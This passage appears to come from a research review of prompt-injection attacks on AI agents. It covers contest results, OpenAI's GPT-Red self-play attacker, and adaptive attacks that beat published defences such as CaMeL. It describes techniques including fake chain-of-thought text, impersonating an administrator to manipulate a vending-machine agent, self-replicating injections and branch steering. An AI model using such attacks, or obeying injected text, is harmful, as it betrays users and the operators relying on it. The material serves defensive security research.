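The one-way pattern limits a method that works well against image classifiers, in which the attacker practises on a substitute model. An attacker can download Qwen and practise on it, but the attacks that worked on Qwen never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen because none of them worked on any closed model. Attacks collected from weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one, but any attack that has worked on a strong model is worth trying on all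 other models.

### How much the rates depend on the contest

The Arena's participants knew the conversation and the target action in advance. They also faced less protection than a real attacker might, because the organisers asked companies to turn off the separate filters that some put around their models. The rates therefore apply to the models alone, and a finished product with filters could resist more attacks.

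Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, so that models with this feature would not have an advantage. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the later transfer tests, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, the only model compared, 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. In MCPTox's tool-poisoning tests, however, reasoning made Qwen3 models much easier to attack. The Arena's figures for models tested without reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the same models with it switched on.

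The contest also gave participants only one place to write and the agent only one turn, so nobody could start with a harmless message and build on the agent's response, as real attackers can.

Participants could choose which model to attack, and Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts while Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600. The organisers reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a differently ordered list. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The large differences in success rate between models are therefore probably real, but the small ones may not be.

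A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, which makes the exact percentages less certain than they look. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that call tools. An interval that narrow would result from treating tens of thousands of attempts as independent, but one person's attempts resemble each other, and participants reused whatever worked. Without the participant who wrote the simulation template, several models would have had lower rates despite being just as weak.

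The contest's backers also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and a program judged most of the harmful actions, which left little room for favouritism in the scoring. But companies that help write the scenarios may still have an advantage, because they may already train their models on similar ones.

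### Results from the later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena with new scenarios. Reflection AI lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The most detailed public figures since the first round come from a benchmark that grew out of the contest. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results that Anthropic published in July:

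| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

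An attacker was less likely to succeed in 15 tries against Claude Opus 5 than in one try against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark.

These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's newer models resist known kinds of injection better than its older ones, but weaker evidence about new attacks. After the first round, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. Companies can train on this material, which is one purpose of the contest, but a model might then learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming equally resistant to unfamiliar ones. The government tests of 2025 showed how large that difference can be. The percentages can't be compared directly with those from the first round, which counted every attempt by every participant.

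### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

A more capable model might be better at recognising attacks, or better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. The contests give some support to the first idea, but only in comparisons between models from the same company.

Dziemian and colleagues found no significant link between capability and attack success when they compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that attacks always became less successful as models became more capable, and 0 would mean no linear relation. With only 13 models, a non-significant result (*p* = 0.3) does not show that capability is irrelevant. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect or a slightly harmful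 one.

Capability is a poor guide to which company's model will better resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but attackers in the 2025 challenge succeeded slightly more often against it (2.58% compared with 2.41%).

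Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were usually more robust. In the Arena, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was also the most robust of them in the July figures.

Models from one company tend to share much of their training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of capability. But a company may put more safety work into its best model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

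### A bounty on agents in real products

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection AI describes it as a three-week bounty on "production agent harnesses", the software that runs agents in real products. The contest could address an objection to the first Arena, which tested models without some of their usual protection. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Neither Kahn's article nor Reflection AI's report, published in November, includes any results.

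Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill than jailbreaking a chatbot did at the company's first contest in September 2024. Participants now have to set up test environments and plant their text where the agent will find it. In 2024, they could jailbreak some openly available Chinese chatbots within minutes, and the best-protected American ones usually within about a day. The most successful red-teamer then was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models.

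Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team AI systems. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but only because the company has worked to keep them interested. Its new contest platform includes training for beginners. The shortage could also make future results misleading, because success rates will fall if the most skilled attackers stop taking part, even if the models have not improved.

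## Can AI models do the red teaming?

Skilled human red-teamers are scarce, and even a contest as large as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced fewer than 9,000 successful attacks. AI companies have therefore begun to train language models to attack other language models. The most detailed public account is of GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026.

### Why companies automate attacks

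Companies use attacks both to find weaknesses in models and to train models to resist attacks, and training needs far more examples. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that training requires. A model trained on a small collection may also learn to resist those attacks but stay vulnerable to others, according to the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

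Google DeepMind (2025) called searching for attacks by hand "slow and inefficient", and built an automated system that constantly attacks its Gemini models. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which software repeatedly rewrites a malicious email to try to make an agent disclose sensitive information.

According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that did not work. Indirect prompt injection was especially difficult because an attacker might want anything from a stolen file to a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader could judge such different goals. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker to test the browser agent in ChatGPT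 Atlas, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

### How self-play works

GPT-Red was trained with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-play, an attacker and a defender train at the same time, so each one's progress makes the other's task harder. This is the adversarial training used for image classifiers, except that a language model, rather than a gradient search, finds the attacks.

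If the defender were the email assistant, one round would go like this:

1. The software chooses a task for the assistant, such as summarising the inbox.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the assistant send out private data, and one place to write, such as the body of an email.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the assistant, sees what happened and revises it.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Programs and language models check that it follows the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns no reward.
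5. The assistant does its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The assistant earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.
6. The software updates both models.

The validity check is necessary because reinforcement learning rewards cheating if it raises the score. A real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetches it, so GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool result or a few unimportant files. Flawed grading can also reward attacks that do no harm. In one task, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program would count the Chinese characters as a violation, although they posed no security risk.

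Requiring the defender to finish its task rules out another shortcut, which would be to ignore every email.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, which encouraged attacks on each defender's particular weaknesses. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight.

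GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent products. Its first attacks were commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembles the defender's own reasoning, so the defender treats the text as something it has already worked out. Wallace and colleagues call this a "fake chain-of-thought" attack. Another research group discovered it independently, so criminals could presumably discover it too.

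### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the Arena, using GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Nine months earlier, in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had found in *The attacker moves second* that skilled people beat automated methods. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. The findings are compatible because the earlier one was about the automated methods of its time, and GPT-Red had much more training than any previously documented attacker.

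But the gap between 84% and 13% probably exaggerates GPT-Red's advantage. In the original contest, people breached Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, so the same crowd probably breached GPT-5.1 in more than 13%. The human figure is more likely the average success rate of individual attacks, which is how Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison. If so, OpenAI compared attacks that GPT-Red had refined over many tries with typical human attacks rather than the crowd's best.

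GPT-Red succeeded partly because it could practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped as well.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an attacker model does better when it learns from failed attempts. They gave the model a fixed number of queries and compared making independent attempts with revising one attack after each result. Revising worked better, especially when the attacker had many queries.

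### Attacks on a vending machine and a coding agent

OpenAI next tried GPT-Red on a working product. Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had to make Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three by falsely presenting a message as coming from a trusted administrator.

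GPT-Red had first practised on a close simulation that showed which tools the agent called. An outside attacker would have to build a similar simulation or practise on the real machine, where failed attempts might attract attention. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent, but it involved only one product. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the results.

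The other test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red tried to steal data in ten scenarios outside its training. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from the others. GPT-5.5, which had the same software but not GPT-Red's training, made similar progress on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Each attacker had three runs, so the result does not depend on a single lucky one, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

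According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. Agents that read the injected text put it into their own emails and files. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated a similar email worm in 2023, but they designed it by hand. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools, and it plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

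### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

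A model trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker. Results from other tests of GPT-5.6 are much less uniform:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections against Sol | GPT-Red | 0.05% per query |
| Indirect injections against Sol | GPT-Red, in scenarios similar to the Arena's | 3.77% per query |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training, including all agentic coding | GPT-Red | From 11% to almost 50%, depending on the test |
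| Replayed attacks from the 2025 Arena | People | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, against Sol | People, in later rounds of the Arena | 27.0% within 15 attempts |

The third row reports a deliberately difficult test. For part of it, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every such test, so it had done more than memorise the attacks it was trained on. But these failure rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%.

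The perfect score in the fourth row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were static and written for older models. Sol was far from perfect against a newer list of human attacks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that some "stronger" prompt injections still succeed, at a rate of 3.8%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the unrounded figure, 3.77%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. The Decoder notes that a sizable number of attacks would get through if attackers made hundreds or thousands of attempts.

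The three GPT-5.6 models also show that relying on one attacker can be misleading. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. The order was reversed in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July, where human attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. One possible explanation is that the smaller models learned to recognise GPT-Red's style without becoming as good at resisting other attacks.

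There is still good evidence that self-play improves training. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against attackers that did not learn. The defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and became the most robust on tests not used in training.

### Injection rates in recent system cards

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now often include results from outside attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lets readers directly compare GPT-Red with Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the 2026 contests.

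| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's own test, but by a factor of only about three in the outside one. The two tests count successes differently, so these factors are not strictly comparable, but the outside result is more concerning. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards were enabled in Gray Swan's test, so some of the improvement may come from protections around the model. The 27.0% for Sol is higher than the 20.0% in Anthropic's results, which suggests that the two companies used different settings or selections of attacks.

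In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the success rate of attacks varied widely with the number of attempts and the type of agent. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of the attacks worked.

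By June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 had reported the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the card also gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks differed from those used on OpenAI's coding agent, so the results do not show which company's agent is safer.

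Fixed tests soon stop distinguishing between models. In the GPT-5.6 card, Sol resisted every known attack delivered through connected services such as email, although GPT-Red could still find attacks that worked on it. OpenAI dropped the older test of known attacks from Astra's card because recent models all scored highly. An automated attacker can keep a test difficult by finding new attacks, but only if it keeps improving as the defender does. Astra now resists 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injections, so this test may no longer reveal much either.

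### Where people are still needed

GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol made progress on prompt injection, but it resisted jailbreaks over a long conversation only about as well as its predecessors. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. Astra did better on jailbreaks, and the improvement is more convincing because half of the prompts in one of its tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

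GPT-Red also starts with a problem that someone else has defined. It receives a goal, a target and a place to write. A large part of red teaming is finding out where an attacker can write. For example, researchers had to notice that Bunq's assistant read payment descriptions and that a stranger could write one by sending €0.02. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios and types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

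Other AI models can do some of this work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Combining that ability with GPT-Red's could automate much more of a red-teaming exercise. People would still have to decide which systems the testers may attack and which kinds of harm matter most. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers, and Google still uses specialised human teams to attack Workspace, its office software.

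Most companies cannot use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it private, but they can use public tools such as garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA that tests language models for known types of weakness. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it for checking a company's own chatbot. AVID has published the results of one garak test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model resisted 253 of 256 attempts to hijack it with a long prompt. A scan like this is a cheap way to find familiar flaws and check that an update has not brought them back, but it does not replace testing by an adaptive attacker.

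## Which defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Attackers eventually learn how a popular defence works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The firm behind the email assistant should therefore assume that attackers know which filter it uses. Attackers can often buy or download the same filter and practise on it.

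Kerckhoffs's principle also explains why static tests are a poor guide to a defence's strength, as the US government's hijacking tests of January 2025 showed. A defence can pass a static test by blocking the attacks on the list, which its developers may have seen, and still fail against an attack designed to beat it.

### The record from image classifiers

Work on adversarial examples first showed researchers that many defences fail against an attacker who knows them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr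 and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried their own adaptive attacks.

Adversarial training held up better, but only when the software searched for new attacks throughout training instead of reusing a fixed collection. OpenAI later used this approach for language models with GPT-Red.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for language models, using 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The attack success rates first reported for most of them were near zero.

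| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that keeps the model on the user's task or warns it off harmful ones | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, at least 90% against the others |
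| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, 95% against MELON |

The attacks came from four families, all of which repeated the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising versions. One family used gradients, and another used reinforcement learning, as GPT-Red later did. In the third, called search, a language model kept rewriting the best attempts so far. In the fourth, more than 500 people devised attacks, competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

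Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how far a static test can mislead. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. Each cell below gives the success rate of a standard static attack, then that of the search attack.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
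| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure that a developer could truthfully have advertised for Spotlighting comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the static attack worked on this model only 5% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time with or without a defence, so it could not measure what either defence added. Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini a little against the search attack, although results varied a lot between runs.

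The defence MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text. In tests against a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its full design.

People did even better than the search attack. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search attack had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

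### How far those results reach

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they did not test a complete product with several filters, restricted tools and staff who close suspicious accounts. Stacking weak defences could still make an attack slower and more expensive.

The success rates can't be used to rank the defences either. The researchers followed each original paper's test where they could, so the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. PIGuard's filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, which offsets its comparatively good 71%.

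The attackers also had ample resources, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The search attack could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and see the filters' confidence scores. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own copy of the email assistant before writing to a victim.

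*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can reliably find a known password, but it can't protect every private fact in an inbox, because nobody can list them all in advance.

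### Separating the plan from what the model reads

Some designers now assume that attackers will fool the model and limit what a fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. It develops an idea of Willison's from 2023, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. If the user writes, "Tell Anna I can meet on Thursday if I'm free," a CaMeL assistant would work like this:

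1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or calendar entries. It writes a short program that looks up Thursday and, if the user is free, sends Anna a message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. If the program needs to interpret outside text, a second model reads it and returns a value. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees the value.
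4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the firm's security policy.

Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that outside text cannot add a step to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states it formally for the dual-LLM pattern, where an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. In the earlier example of the urgent email, the user asked only for a report, so the program would contain no command to mark the deadline notice as read, and the attack on the inbox would fail. But the second model would still read the attacker's message and could leave the notice out of its summary.

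A wrong answer from the second model can also leak data, for example by copying private notes into a reply that the program was going to send anyway. CaMeL's labels are meant to stop this, but they can miss indirect leaks. Suppose an attacker gets the second model to match its yes-or-no answer to one in a private note, and the program visibly acts differently depending on the answer. The attacker can then work out the note's answer without receiving any of its text.

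CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted because the planning model needs them to write the program. It therefore does not by itself protect against a poisoned description.

### How researchers got round the separation

The separation is incomplete in the handover between agents and in the choice between steps that the plan already allows, and researchers attacked both in 2026.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database could not change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator put the database text into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model then wrote a program that also emailed the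 applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and another for data that the receiving planner cannot see. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the new channels. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of them even without CaMeL. Stronger evidence for the fix is that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had used the route it closes.

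The other weakness, branch steering, affects any plan that depends on what the agent finds. If a stranger sends an invitation for Thursday and it appears in the calendar, the program may treat the user as busy and never write to Anna. The stranger has chosen between two steps that the planner wrote, without adding a new one.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named the problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents need plans with many branches because the planner can't know in advance what each page will look like. A click also has no fixed meaning, since it might open a preview or confirm a payment. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks.

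Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues then built a test around this weakness for *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). Attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 against the adapted CaMeL, so separating the plan gave almost no protection in this test. Their defence, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites each branch may contact and which values it may send, and checks outgoing requests against those limits. It blocked every attack in the test and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. On four benchmarks by other researchers, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. COBRA can't establish whether a branch's condition is true, and sometimes has to ask the user.

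None of these attacks disproves CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent, but they show how much harm the guarantee doesn't cover. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have tested such designs mostly with static attacks, the same method that made the 12 defences look strong before they were broken. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because its plan does not depend on the injected text, so their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios they chose. They suggest testing it on tasks where the next step depends on outside data.

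### What the separation costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Losses were larger in later tests. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added CaMeL to each agent in a team doing industrial tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Their new channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Foerster and colleagues' version for computer use kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

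The cost depends mostly on whether a planner can know the steps in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all do, and put useful instructions in the outside text, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
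|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI's filter | 0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks changes to an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect score against attacks means little here, because an assistant that completes no tasks is easy to secure. Real office work probably lies between this benchmark, which is close to a worst case for CaMeL, and AgentDojo, which is close to a best case.

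*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less extreme trade-off. On newly written cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% would be a single attack. The filter might also do worse against an attacker who adapts to it.

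Google has adopted part of the idea in its Chrome browser. The Gemini model that plans the browser's actions still reads untrusted pages, and Google acknowledges that this leaves it open to injection. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only a description of the action, and the browser restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. An injected page is therefore less likely to influence the check, but the check still relies on a model's judgement and carries no guarantee like CaMeL's.

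### Narrower assistants

CaMeL tries to secure a general assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and ask what a more limited agent could do safely. They describe six patterns, which the email assistant could use as follows.

| Pattern | How the email assistant would work | What an attacker could still do |
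|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little through email, but the assistant cannot discuss the mail either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the content of a message that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own email wrongly sorted |
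| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads mail and has none | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Supply false content or steer a branch |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through text that remains |

Map-reduce works particularly well in the urgent email example. If a separate model judges each message, the attacker's text never reaches the model that judges the deadline notice, and the notice stays on the list. But the assistant could no longer compare messages, so it might miss that a later email had cancelled the deadline.

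Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, allowing an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session. The first two roughly match their counterparts in Willison's trifecta, but the third is broader because it covers changing anything as well as sending information out. Marking a deadline notice as read is a change, so Meta's rule would apply to that attack too.

Meta describes ways to remove one of the properties from an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. Any of these stops a stranger's email from leading to stolen data. The rule does not cover less serious harm, such as a false summary, and Meta presents it as a supplement to other precautions. Meta gives no figures for the loss of usefulness, but an assistant that ignored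 every new correspondent would be little help to a sales team.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login does not establish which actions the user has authorised. If an assistant asked to summarise the inbox has no permission to send or delete anything, no injection can make it do so. Least privilege does not help when the task needs the permission, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes about agents that have to send email.

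Progent applies the principle to each tool call. A language model writes rules for the task, and ordinary code enforces them. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues then tested it with a small Qwen model, using both static attacks and an adaptive attack written with Progent in mind. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably not very strong, since it did worse than the static ones. The researchers used a single hand-written template for it and describe the result as one small-scale data point.

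Rules that are too strict also block legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' tests on four models, agents using Progent completed 3% to 25% of tasks, while undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. Over a long task, Progent's rules eventually blocked almost every useful tool. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that an adapted version of Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured.

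### Asking a person to confirm

Many of these designs leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it. Confirmation is meant to guarantee that no sensitive action runs without a person's consent, but that depends on whether the person sees the relevant details and is still paying attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. A test described by the website Hyrax provides more direct evidence. People in the test stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands among those they reviewed (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

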